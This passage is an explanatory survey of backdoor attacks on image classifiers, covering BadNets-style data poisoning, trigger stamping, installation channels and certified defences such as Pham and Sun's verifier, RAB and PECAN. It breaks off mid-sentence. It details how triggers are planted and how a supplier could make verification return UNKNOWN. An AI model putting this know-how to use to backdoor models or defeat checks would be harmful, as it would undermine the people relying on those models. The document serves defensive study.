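# Parameter attacks, whole-input triggers and uncontrollable backdoors: why defences built for fixed triggers may not cover them

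## How a backdoor works and what a fixed trigger is

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model. The model gives an output an attacker chose when a certain condition holds, and behaves normally otherwise. The trigger is the change to an input, or the property of an input, that activates the backdoor. In a typical case, an image classifier reads street signs correctly but labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign when somebody sticks a small yellow square on it. Many users download their models, collect training images from the web or pay another company to do the training, and each of these practices gives an outsider a chance to interfere.

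The US standards agency NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that researchers designed most backdoor mitigations for image classifiers and fixed trigger patterns, such as that yellow square. Attackers can also spread a trigger over the whole image or write the backdoor directly into the model's parameters, and some backdoors have no trigger that anyone can apply at will. Whether a defence works against these backdoors, even one with a mathematical proof, depends on what its designers assumed about the attack.

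### Classifiers, weights and training data

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. To the computer the image is a row of numbers. A greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, is 784 numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier is a function F_Θ that turns these numbers into one score per label, and its answer is the label with the highest score. Θ stands for the model's parameters, mostly its weights: numbers, often millions of them, that fix how strongly each intermediate value affects the next. A neural network does the calculation in layers. Each layer takes the values a₍ᵢ₋₁₎ from the layer before and computes

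aᵢ = φ(wᵢ a₍ᵢ₋₁₎ + bᵢ)

where wᵢ holds the weights, bᵢ holds further parameters called biases, and φ is a simple fixed function, for example one that replaces negative numbers by zero.

The training data are pairs of an image xᵢ and its correct label zᵢ. The training algorithm adjusts the weights Θ to make the sum of the losses L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ) small, where L measures how far the model's scores are from the correct label. The user then checks accuracy on a validation set of labelled images kept out of training. Both steps leave room for a backdoor, because learning any pattern that predicts the labels lowers the loss, even if the pattern is unrelated to the task, and the validation set measures behaviour only on the images it contains.

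### The BadNets attack

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who sends a network design to an outside trainer and accepts the returned weights if their accuracy on a private validation set is high enough. Because the user has fixed the design, a malicious trainer can't use the easier method of adding a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's answer. The trainer has to find weights that make one ordinary network both answer normal inputs accurately and change its answer when the trigger is present.

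Gu and colleagues found such weights by data poisoning, which means planting a backdoor by altering training examples or their labels. Their first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images and brightened a single pixel, or in another version a small pattern of pixels, in the bottom right corner of each copy. They gave the copies the attacker's chosen label and trained the network on them along with the original images. That corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so no unaltered image could set off the backdoor by accident.

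The single-pixel attack was tested on all 90 ordered pairs of different digits. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network, which was 99.5% accurate. On stamped images, they failed to give the attacker's label at most 0.09% of the time. A harder variant, in which the trigger makes the network label every digit as the next one up, failed on 0.56% of stamped images. The attack still worked when stamped copies made up only 10% of the training data.

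The street-sign experiment used stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. The three backdoored networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor still had some effect after partial retraining on Swedish signs. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger, while the accuracy of a network without a backdoor, retrained the same way, fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

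Two details of this work are often overlooked. First, poisoned data alone was not enough in some of the digit attacks. The researchers also had to change the step size and batch size before training would converge, which an attacker who can only add images to a public dataset cannot do. Second, they defined triggers broadly. Their trigger rule is a function P(x) that equals 1 for inputs that activate the backdoor and 0 for the rest. Wherever P(x) = 1, the backdoored model gives the attacker's label instead of the honest model's. This definition doesn't require a patch, a small change, or any change to the input, although the researchers used a patch in their tests.

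### The stamping formula

A patch trigger is a small pattern that replaces the pixels at one place in the image. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, write the replacement out pixel by pixel. Let x be the image, t a patch of height h and width w, and (p, q) the position of the patch's top left corner. For colour channel c, row i and column j, the stamped image x′ is

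x′[c, i, j] = t[c, i − p, j − q] if p ≤ i < p + h and q ≤ j < q + w

x′[c, i, j] = x[c, i, j] otherwise.

A 3×3 patch on an MNIST digit therefore changes at most 9 of the 784 numbers. A shorter way to write the same thing uses a mask m, which is 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere:

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

Here ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, and t is now the size of the whole image, although only the part under the mask affects the result. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) gives this form for Neural Cleanse, an early detector that lets the mask take values between 0 and 1. Neural Cleanse searches for a mask and a pattern that together push many clean images to one label, and it treats an unusually small mask as evidence of a backdoor. The formula also covers blended triggers. In *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor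 Attacks* (2025), the attacker mixes the trigger and image with a blending weight α, which is equivalent to replacing m with αm, and α = 1 gives the plain stamp.

A trigger is fixed when t and m are the same for every input. Pham and Sun assume a fixed trigger, with the same stamp at the same position on every image. They can handle a few triggers that depend on the image, such as a photographic filter, by modelling the trigger as a function of the image, but they leave out input-specific triggers in general, with good reason. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly so that a model without a backdoor gets it wrong, and that alteration counts as an input-specific trigger. Ruling out all input-specific triggers would therefore mean ruling out all adversarial examples, which is a much harder problem.

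Models without a backdoor also have weaknesses that look like fixed triggers. One is the universal adversarial patch, a pattern that misleads a model on many inputs even though nobody planted a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) calls this a "ghost" backdoor. An attacker has to compute the patch for a particular model, while someone who plants a backdoor can choose any trigger, and planted triggers usually succeed far more often. For someone who has only the finished model, the success rate may be the main way to tell the two apart.

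### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them for a model f, test images x with true labels y, and an operation T that applies the trigger:

clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]

attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = attacker's label]

The attacker wants accuracy on clean inputs to match that of a model without a backdoor, and the attack success rate to be close to 100%. If the test set includes images that already belong to the attacker's target class, a trigger that does nothing will still show a success rate of around 10% on a ten-class model without a backdoor, assuming the test set is balanced.

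An attack success rate is also measured for one particular trigger, and researchers have used very different triggers. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) collected the settings of earlier attacks and found patches from a single pixel up to a quarter of the image, and poisoning rates (the poisoned share of the training set) from 0.5% to 50%. They then trained 11,120 backdoored models and found that trigger size influenced the result more than the poisoning rate did. So the "small patches" used to test a defence may have been any of a fairly wide range of sizes.

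### How a backdoor gets in

A backdoor's installation channel is the route by which it enters a model. The channel can be the data, the training procedure, the weights, or the machine's memory at run time. Gao and colleagues distinguish six situations in which an attacker gets access to one or more of these.

| Situation | What the attacker must control | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Some training examples, with or without their labels; the victim trains honestly | Data |
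| Collaborative learning | One or a few of the participants who jointly train a model | Data or weights |
| Outsourced training | The whole training run and the weights that come out of it | Data, training procedure or weights |
| Code poisoning | A software library that the victim trains with; no access to the victim's data or network design | Training procedure |
| Pretrained model | A published model that the victim reuses or adapts | Weights |
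| After deployment | A way to corrupt the memory that holds the weights, for example by flipping bits | Memory at run time |

Other authors use coarser categories. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, separates attackers who can manipulate only the training data from those who control training. NIST distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model and its parameters. The finer division is more useful for judging a defence, because each channel removes something a defender could otherwise inspect. A filter for suspicious training images has no images to check when the attacker delivers finished weights, which includes parameter attacks, where the attacker edits the weights directly. An outside trainer can also build evasion of known defences into the training objective, as Gao and colleagues point out. Inspection before deployment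 cannot detect bits that are flipped afterwards.

After an attacker plants a backdoor, someone usually also has to add the trigger to an input when the model is in use. This is why NIST lists control of test data as one of the requirements for backdoor poisoning.

### Three ways to measure a change

Many defences limit a trigger's size, which can be defined in several ways. For example, a trigger might change an input's four values by (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

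- ℓ0 counts the values that change. Here it is 2.
- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Here it is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. Here it is 0.4.

Which of two changes is smaller can depend on which of these measures is used. A white 3×3 patch on a black corner of an MNIST digit has an ℓ0 size of 9, an ℓ2 size of 3 and an ℓ∞ size of 1 (the maximum). Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an ℓ0 size of 784 (the maximum), an ℓ2 size of 2.8 and an ℓ∞ size of 0.1. The two changes are nearly equal by ℓ2, but the patch is much smaller by ℓ0 and ten times larger by ℓ∞.

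### Empirical defences and certificates

The evidence for an empirical defence, such as Neural Cleanse, is that it stopped the attacks its designers tried. Such defences can be useful, but they have no formal guarantee, and *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with the defence in mind, often break them.

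A certificate is a proof that no attack within a defined set succeeds, including attacks nobody has invented yet. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) surveys certificates against adversarial examples and makes two distinctions that carry over to backdoors. A deterministic method never certifies a vulnerable model, while a probabilistic one may do so with a small stated probability, such as 0.1%. A complete method returns "not verified" only when a successful attack exists, while an incomplete one may also return it because its estimates are too loose. Complete verification is NP-complete, so it does not scale to networks of ordinary size, and much of the field relies on incomplete methods. When an incomplete method fails to verify a model, that is only weak evidence that the model is vulnerable.

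Certificates against backdoors differ a great deal in their mathematics, but they share a general form:

For every trigger in family F and every attacker action within budget B, outcome O holds for object M.

Pham and Sun take one trained network as M. F contains every patch of a given shape, at any one position, and O is that no such patch produces the attacker's label at a chosen success rate of θ or more, up to a stated statistical error. The proof starts from the network's current weights, so it applies however a backdoor might have got in, but it assumes that nobody changes the weights afterwards.

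*RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) instead certifies that the prediction on a test image is the same as it would have been without the attacker's changes to the training images. Here M is an ensemble of models, trained by a special process on noisy copies of the training set. The attacker may add patterns δ₁, …, δᵣ to r training images as long as √(‖δ₁‖₂² + … + ‖δᵣ‖₂²) stays below a certified radius R, the largest change that the certificate covers. Since the sum runs over all poisoned images, stamping the white 3×3 patch from above on the dark corners of 100 training images gives a value of 30, compared with 3 for a single image. *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* certifies that the predicted label for a given test input stays the same when the attacker adds, deletes or rewrites up to a certain number of training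 examples in any way.

It makes little sense to ask which of these is strongest until we know which triggers are in F, what B allows the attacker to do, and what M is.

A proof about 3×3 patches does not show whether the network resists a faint image laid over the whole picture, because that trigger requires a different F. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) similarly points out that certificates against small input changes also rule out backdoors that work like such changes, but do not protect against a semantic backdoor, whose trigger is an ordinary feature of the scene, and can fail against an attacker who uses a different measure of size.

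A guarantee that covers up to 50 poisoned examples does not cover 51. It also does not cover an attacker who edits the weights and leaves the training data alone, because that attack cannot be measured in poisoned examples.

A proof about M may not apply to a modified version of M. Retraining the last layer of a certified network, or rounding its weights so that it fits on a phone, produces a new function with new outputs, and the original certificate does not automatically cover it.

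## Proving that a finished network has no small-patch backdoor

Pham and Sun's verifier needs only the trained network and some ordinary test images to rule out patches that reach a success rate of θ. The user chooses θ, the patch size and the target label. It returns SAFE, UNSAFE (with a working trigger) or UNKNOWN.

An inner procedure checks whether one patch can make the network misclassify every image in a small set. An outer procedure repeats that check on random sets and uses the results to derive a statement about θ.

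### Searching for one patch that fools a whole set

Consider an example with K handwritten digits from MNIST, a 3×3 patch and one target label. The inner procedure picks a position for the patch and treats the nine pixels there as unknowns, each with a value from 0 to 1. The other 775 pixels of each image stay fixed. All K images share the same nine unknowns because a fixed trigger puts the same patch on every image.

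Next, the procedure must work out which scores the network could give as those nine pixels vary. With 256 grey levels there are about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible patches, too many to try. Pham and Sun therefore use abstract interpretation, a program analysis technique that runs a calculation once on a whole set of inputs and keeps bounds that are certain to contain every true result. The simplest bounds are intervals, which can be very loose. Suppose two neurons both compute the value of the same free pixel. Each lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts their difference between −1 and 1, although it is always 0. DeepPoly, the version Pham and Sun chose, avoids this error by also storing a lower and an upper bound for each neuron as linear expressions in the neurons of the previous layer.

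The bounds are still somewhat loose at the activation functions. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, bends at zero, so a single straight line can't match it. If a neuron's input z may lie anywhere between −1 and 1, DeepPoly uses the line (z + 1)/2 as the upper bound on its output. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the bound allows anything up to 0.5. This slack builds up from layer to layer, so the analysis may fail to rule out an impossible attack, though it never rules out a possible one.

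A successful patch must make the target label's score higher than every other score. For each image, the procedure uses the bounds to turn this requirement into a constraint on the nine unknowns. If the highest possible score for the target is below the lowest possible score for some other label, no patch at this position can make the network assign the target label to that image. This rules out the position, so the procedure skips the remaining images. If no image rules out the position, the procedure combines the constraints from all K images and passes them to a solver.

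Analysing the images together can rule out a patch position even when an attacker could fool each image separately. Suppose the patch is a single pixel, and only a pixel brighter than 0.6 can fool image A, while only one darker than 0.4 can fool image B. No single patch at that position can fool both images, so the position is safe.

A 3×3 patch fits on a 28×28 image in 26 × 26 = 676 positions, and the set counts as SAFE only if the procedure rules out all of them. When the solver proposes a patch, the procedure tests it on the real network, because loose bounds can produce patches that don't work. If the patch fails, an optimiser searches for one that works by reducing the gap between the target's score and the highest other score, summed over the K images. If that also fails, the position remains undecided, and the result for the set is UNKNOWN unless another position yields a trigger.

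### From sets of images to a success rate

Real triggers seldom work on every image. A trigger that works on a share θ of images fools all K randomly drawn images with probability θᴷ, which is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, for θ = 0.9 and K = 5. If the network has such a trigger, the inner procedure can return SAFE on at most about 41% of random sets. A clearly higher share of SAFE results is evidence that no such trigger exists.

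Pham and Sun measure this evidence with the sequential probability ratio test, which updates after every round and stops once the result is clear enough. They put a margin of 0.01 on either side of 0.41, which gives p₀ ≈ 0.42 and p₁ ≈ 0.40. After n rounds, z of them SAFE, the test computes

(p₁/p₀)ᶻ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᶻ

and declares the network SAFE for this label once the value falls to β/(1 − α) or lower. Here α and β are the permitted error probabilities. With both at 0.01 the threshold is about 0.0101. Each SAFE round multiplies the value by about 0.952 and every other round by about 1.034, so the fewest rounds that can reach the threshold is 95, all of them SAFE.

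In Pham and Sun's worked example, a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, label 0 took exactly 95 rounds. Label 2 took 188, so by the formula 55 of them did not return SAFE. Most of these rounds are needed to distinguish 0.40 from 0.42. If a 90% trigger existed, the probability of even six SAFE rounds in a row would be below 0.5%.

The choice of K is a compromise. With K = 1, the inner procedure will very often find an attack, because a patch that fools the network on one image is just an adversarial example. A large K makes each round slower and raises the SAFE rate a backdoored network could reach towards 100%, so the test needs more rounds to tell the two cases apart. The table shows the effect of K, assuming the same error settings throughout. The times are averages per target label for a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 50 neurons.

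| Success rate θ | Images per round K | Chance that such a trigger fools all K | Fewest rounds for SAFE | Time measured by Pham and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 0.59 | 95 | 5 h 42 min |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 150 | 8 h 14 min |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.33 | 155 | 9 h 12 min |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.11 | 206 | 10 h (time limit) |

Weaker backdoors therefore take more computation to rule out. The test can also end in UNKNOWN when the network has no 90% trigger, because different sets of five images may be fooled by different patches, none of which works widely. The error probability applies to each label separately, so if ten labels are declared SAFE with a 1% chance of error each, the chance that at least one verdict is wrong could be as high as 10%.

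### What the experiments found

Pham and Sun collected 51 networks trained on clean MNIST data. Forty-five were very small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. The other six came from an existing benchmark. Three of these were larger fully connected networks, the widest with 1,024 neurons per layer, and three were convolutional. All the tests used 3×3 patches.

Their most prominent result is verifying 455 of 510 tasks (ten labels for each of 51 networks), or 89%. For each task, they took the first 100 test images, dropped those that the network misclassified or already assigned the target label, and checked whether one patch could fool the network on all the rest. Ruling this out is a weak guarantee, because a trigger with a 90% success rate would work on 100 random images at once with a probability of only about 0.003%, so a network with a usable backdoor could pass. The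 455 successes show that the bounds are often tight enough to decide a task, including on the six larger networks, but they don't show that 89% of the networks are free of backdoors.

The test for a stated success rate needed much more computation, and Pham and Sun ran it on only six of the small networks, two each with ReLU, sigmoid and tanh activations. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, they verified all ten labels for three of the ReLU and sigmoid networks and nine labels for the fourth. The bounds are less precise for tanh, and the larger tanh network hit the ten-hour limit in every setting. On the smaller one, with θ lowered to 0.8, the search found working triggers for labels 2 and 5, although nobody had planted a backdoor. UNSAFE is still the correct verdict, because the definition depends on what a patch does to the outputs, not on whether someone planted it.

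To test whether the search could find planted triggers, Pham and Sun trained 45 more networks with a white 3×3 square in one corner of 20% of the training images. The search recovered the exact white square for 33 of them. They did not run it on the other 12 because the attack had failed. Some of these networks gave every image the target label, and in the rest the square worked on less than 80% of images.

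The search succeeded on every network where the attack had worked, but under favourable conditions. Before searching, Pham and Sun stamped the planted square on the test images and kept only those on which it succeeded, which guaranteed that a perfect trigger existed for the remaining images. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't select images this way. The experiment also tested only the search for triggers, not the full procedure, so the evidence that a backdoored network won't receive a SAFE verdict comes from the theorem.

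### Why the installation channel does not matter

None of the theorem's premises concern training, so a SAFE verdict covers edited weights as well as poisoned data. Pham and Sun discuss attackers who poison only images that already belong to the target class, so that a person checking the training set sees nothing mislabelled. This precaution doesn't help against a verifier that never uses the training set. However, all the backdoored networks in their experiments came from poisoned data, so only the theorem supports the claim about edited weights.

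Somebody who controls the weights can still make a proof harder to obtain. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes Relusplitter, a program that rewrites a network into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. Its developers built it to produce difficult test cases for verification tools. A malicious supplier could use the same idea to make a buyer's check more likely to return UNKNOWN instead of SAFE or UNSAFE. If the verifier has no errors, this rewriting wouldn't make a backdoored network pass, apart from the stated statistical error.

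A proof for 3×3 patches, target label 0 and θ = 0.9 also doesn't rule out a 4×4 patch, two marks in opposite corners, a different target label, or a trigger that works on 70% of images. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can try several times. The success rate is measured on the test images, so the proof doesn't cover inputs that look nothing like them.

Backdoors that affect only one class need a separate test. If a trigger makes the network label Bob as Alice but doesn't change how it labels anyone else, its success rate over all images is far below 0.9, and the general test would probably miss it. Pham and Sun suggest drawing only images of the affected class. For ten digits, this would mean testing 90 pairs of original and target labels instead of ten targets.

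For triggers of an unusual shape, Pham and Sun propose verifying a square large enough to contain the shape, and they claim that the result would remain sound. This needs an extra condition, because the combined constraints give every pixel in the square one value shared by all K images. An irregular trigger leaves some of those pixels untouched, and the untouched pixels differ from image to image. The proof carries over if they are the same in all the images, as in MNIST's dark corners, or if the procedure ruled out each position using a single image, but it doesn't carry over in general. For the same reason, a proof about 3×3 patches doesn't always cover 2×2 patches. A larger square also gives looser bounds, and Pham and Sun expect the method to be mostly inconclusive for triggers that cover the whole image.

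### The same question for standard verification tools

In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues (2022) aimed to use existing verification tools rather than write a new one. They define a network as poisoned if some patch makes it assign the same target label to all but at most k images in a finite test set. Unlike Pham and Sun, they add no statistical step, so the property concerns only the images in that set.

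The algorithm takes one image, one patch position and one label, and uses a standard tool to search for pixel values that produce the label. If the tool finds some, the algorithm tries the same patch on the other images. A successful trigger may miss at most k images, so if the patch misses more, the algorithm excludes those exact pixel values and runs the tool again. When no remaining patch works on an image at any position or for any label, every successful trigger must miss that image. After finding k + 1 such images, the algorithm reports that the network is free of poisoning.

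The logic is valid, but excluding one patch at a time makes almost no progress among 10²¹ possibilities. In practice, a proof needs k + 1 images on which no patch works. This is a much stronger condition than having no backdoor, and many clean networks will fail it. The algorithm as written also returns the same answer when the search runs out of time as when it has proved that no patch exists, so enough timeouts can produce a verdict of "poisoning free". Returning a separate "unknown" would fix this, as in Pham and Sun's method, where an undecided round counts against a SAFE verdict.

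The experiments used Sun and colleagues' algorithm to find triggers. With 16 MNIST images and k set to 15, a patch only had to fool one image to qualify. Patches found on two small backdoored networks sent about 95% to 97% of test images to the target label on those networks, although they didn't always match the planted trigger in position or pixel values. A patch found on a clean network was less effective, succeeding on 57.3% of images on that network and 68.2% on a second clean network, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Sun and colleagues report no completed proof that a network is free of poisoning.

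When a network is too large for the tools, a small network is trained on the same data, and a trigger found in it is tried on the large one. Triggers from the small MNIST networks worked on 39.9% to 81.1% of images in two larger convolutional networks. On traffic signs, the tool took 85 minutes to find a trigger in a network with about 140,000 parameters. That trigger worked on just over 30% of images in the same network and on 60% in a network with about 494,000 parameters.

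With this shortcut, the proof is no longer independent of how the backdoor was installed. The small network picks up the backdoor because it learns from the same poisoned data. If an attacker edited the large network's weights and left the data clean, the small network would have no backdoor to find. A proof about the small network also doesn't automatically cover the large one. Sun and colleagues suggest ways to extend it but leave them for later work.

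### Network sizes since 2023

Later work has made better use of the fact that a trigger is the same on every image. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, also start from a finished model and need no training data. They compute a lower bound on the model's accuracy under the worst single change δ that can be added to every image without altering any pixel by more than ε. Their method first bounds each image's scores by linear functions of δ, then uses these bounds to search for the δ that causes the most misclassifications. The number of yes-or-no variables in this search depends on the number of images and classes, not on the size of the network.

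For one adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 32/255, a standard method that allows a different worst-case change for each image guaranteed 54.3% accuracy. Requiring the same change for every image raised the guarantee to 67.0%. Zeng and colleagues also derive a correction that extends the result from a sample to the population of images. In one example with 1,000 images and ε = 6/255, it guaranteed accuracy above 84.7% with 90% confidence. But the bounds weaken quickly as networks get bigger. For the largest MNIST network they tried, the guarantee was 0% at ε = 8/255 after ordinary training, even with a shared change.

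Zeng and colleagues' method doesn't replace Pham and Sun's for patches. A white square on a black background has an ℓ∞ size of 1, so ε has to be 1, which also allows the attacker to replace the entire image. Zeng and colleagues found that they couldn't use their guarantee to distinguish poisoned networks from clean ones at this size.

*Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (Banerjee and Singh, 2024) improves the bounds. Earlier verifiers for shared changes linked the runs on different images only through their inputs, as Pham and Sun do with shared pixels. Banerjee and Singh link the runs at every layer and report substantially more precise results. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) presents a way to train networks to be provably robust to shared changes. Only someone who trains the network can use this method, so it is of little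 use to a buyer checking a finished one.

General verification tools are now being tried on far larger networks. The largest on the 2026 competition's list is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while Pham and Sun's full test for a stated success rate covered networks of at most about 50,000. But the list only shows which networks the tools were asked to check, and many of the tasks concern small changes to one image. Even these can be difficult. For one set of benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues report that the winning tool, given 1,000 seconds per task, left 2,994 of 60,000 tasks undecided on six convolutional networks.

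None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is about backdoors. One obstacle was the competition's standard language for stating properties, which until 2026 couldn't express a property that involves several runs of the same network, such as "one patch fools five images". The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, was designed to fix such gaps, so tool developers could now take up backdoor tasks in a common format.

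The computing time is harder to reduce. With θ = 0.9 and K = 5, a SAFE verdict for one label takes at least 95 rounds, and each SAFE round requires at least one analysis of the network at each of 676 positions, for a total of at least 64,220 analyses. At one second each, they would take almost 18 hours on a single processor. The 138-million-parameter classifier takes images 224 pixels wide and high, which have 73 times as many positions for the same patch.

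## Certificates that limit the poisoned data or the size of the trigger

Pham and Sun's verifier is slow because it has to bound the values in every layer of a network. Randomised smoothing only needs the model's outputs. The defender adds different random noise to many copies of an input and returns the label the model gives most often. If 95% of the copies are labelled "7", a small change to the input can't change enough of those labels to alter the result. Researchers first used this method against adversarial examples, adding noise only to the test image. For backdoors, they also added noise to the training data.

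### Noise on the training data

*On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020) made the first attempt. It treats training and prediction as a single function f(X, y, x), which takes the training images X, their labels y and a test image x, and returns a label. An attacker may change entries in all three, and the certificate holds up to a limit on the total number of changes. The defender adds noise that keeps each entry unchanged with probability 0.9 and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen at random. Each draw of noise produces a new training set, so the defender has to train a new classifier for each draw.

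In a very small experiment, Wang and colleagues tested the approach on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart after training on 100 images, with every pixel reduced to black or white. The training pixels, the training labels and the pixels of one test image add up to 79,284 entries. With 10,000 two-layer networks, they could guarantee a correct answer for 36% of test images if the attacker changes at most two entries in total. That doesn't cover even the smallest BadNets-style attack, which changes three entries: one training pixel, that image's label and one test pixel. They concluded that the approach works in theory but that existing smoothing methods have limited effectiveness.

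Weber and colleagues obtained a more usable certificate, RAB, by certifying less. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the training images only, and the networks in the ensemble vote. Suppose a network trained this way gives the winning label with probability at least p_A and the runner-up with probability at most p_B. The certified radius is then

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

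where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The proof relies on the noise hiding the attacker's patterns. If the patterns are small compared with σ, a noisy poisoned training set looks much like a noisy clean one, and a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, limits how far the vote shares can differ between the two.

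If the attacker adds the same pattern δ to r images, the condition becomes ‖δ‖₂ < R/√r. With σ = 1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 1.28, so the certificate covers a trigger on 100 training images only if the trigger's ℓ2 norm is at most 0.128. Covering the white 3×3 patch on 100 images would require a radius above 30.

Greater agreement among the networks doesn't close this gap. The defender has to estimate p_A from a finite number of networks, and even if 1,000 of them all agree, the defender can only conclude with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.993. This limits R to about 2.5σ. A radius of 30 would therefore need noise with a standard deviation of about 12, on pixels that run from 0 to 1.

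Noise also lowers accuracy, because networks trained on noisy images were not trained on clean ones. RAB partly corrects this by computing a fixed noise vector from a hash of each trained network and adding it to the test image. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image from similar training images, Weber and colleagues can compute the vote exactly without training many models.

RAB's guarantee compares a model trained on the poisoned images with one trained on clean images, both tested on an image that carries the trigger. It doesn't ensure that the prediction is correct, because the model trained on clean images may also misclassify that image, for example if the trigger also works as an adversarial patch.

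Both cases also use the same training labels, including any that the attacker changed. In an attack on stop signs, the comparison model would learn from ordinary pictures of stop signs labelled "speed limit". Weber and colleagues accept this limit, and their certificate does not cover attacks that only change labels.

Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cert-SSBD*, try to get larger radii from the same idea. More noise increases the radius, but it also pushes images near a decision boundary to the wrong label. Cert-SSBD therefore uses stochastic gradient ascent to fit a noise level to each image, with less noise for images near a boundary and more for images further away.

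RAB's proof assumes one noise level for all images, so it doesn't apply directly when noise is fitted to each image. Two neighbouring images then go to two differently smoothed models, and a radius for one doesn't constrain the other. To handle this, Cert-SSBD stores the regions it has certified and adjusts new ones so that regions belonging to different images don't overlap. A proof also has to allow for noise levels fitted to training images that the attacker may have changed. Qiao and colleagues report that Cert-SSBD certifies better than earlier fixed-noise methods on several image datasets. They assume the attacker can only poison the data, and list control of training and changes to the weights as separate kinds of attack.

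### Voting among models trained on separate data

A defender can also limit an attacker's influence with deep partition aggregation, which splits the training set into separate parts, trains one network on each part and takes a vote among the networks. Adding one poisoned example affects only one part, and therefore at most one vote, no matter how large its trigger is. But this certificate, like RAB's, applies to a fixed test image, and a trigger added to that image could also mislead networks trained only on clean data.

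Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, add a check for this. For each test input, they run an existing verification method on every network to prove that no trigger up to a chosen size would change its answer. Networks for which the proof fails abstain. Let N₁ be the number of proven votes for the winning label, N₂ the number for the runner-up and N₃ the number of abstentions. The number of poisoned examples that the vote can tolerate is

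r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t)/2⌋

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down.

Suppose 50 networks classify a picture of a 7. Of these, 36 provably output "7", 5 provably output "1" and 9 abstain. Ties go to the smaller label, so t = 1 and r = ⌊(36 − 5 − 9 − 1)/2⌋ = 10. In the worst case, the trigger makes all 9 abstaining networks output "1", and 10 poisoned examples turn 10 of the proven votes for "7" into votes for "1". "7" still wins, 26 to 24. With 11 poisoned examples, the vote would be 25 to 25, and "1" would win the tie.

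The 10 in this example is the total number of additions and deletions. Changing an existing example counts as one of each, so the vote tolerates only five changed examples. Covering larger triggers also reduces the protection against poisoning. If the larger trigger size raises abstentions to 20, with 26 proven votes for "7" and 4 for "1", r falls to 0.

Zhang and colleagues compare PECAN with their earlier method, BagFlip. BagFlip trains many models on random samples of the training set, with random changes to the features, and its guarantee is probabilistic. Methods of this kind may need thousands of newly trained models for each prediction. A statistical correction lets the defender reuse the models, but only for a fixed number of predictions. BagFlip covers only changes to existing examples, while PECAN also covers additions and deletions.

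On two image datasets and a malware dataset, PECAN's guarantees were competitive with BagFlip's or better. PECAN computed a certificate in seconds, while BagFlip took hours. But PECAN needs enough data to split among its networks. Dividing MNIST's 60,000 training images among 50 networks leaves each with 1,200.

Zhang and colleagues also tested PECAN against two attacks, BadNets and XBA. PECAN reduced the average success rate of BadNets from 90.24% to 0.67%. XBA changes certain features of harmless programs in the training data so that a malware detector learns to treat these features as signs of a safe program. The attacker then gives malware the same features. PECAN reduced the average success rate of XBA from 66.37% to 2.19%. These rates were measured in experiments, and the certificate does not guarantee them.

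More recent work combines random training with noise on the test input. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calls a system (R, ρ)-robust if its prediction stays the same for every training set within distance R of the original and every test input within distance ρ, when both change at once. The proof uses differential privacy, a way to limit how much a random procedure's output depends on any part of its input. A procedure is (ε, δ)-private if, for every possible outcome and every permitted change to the input,

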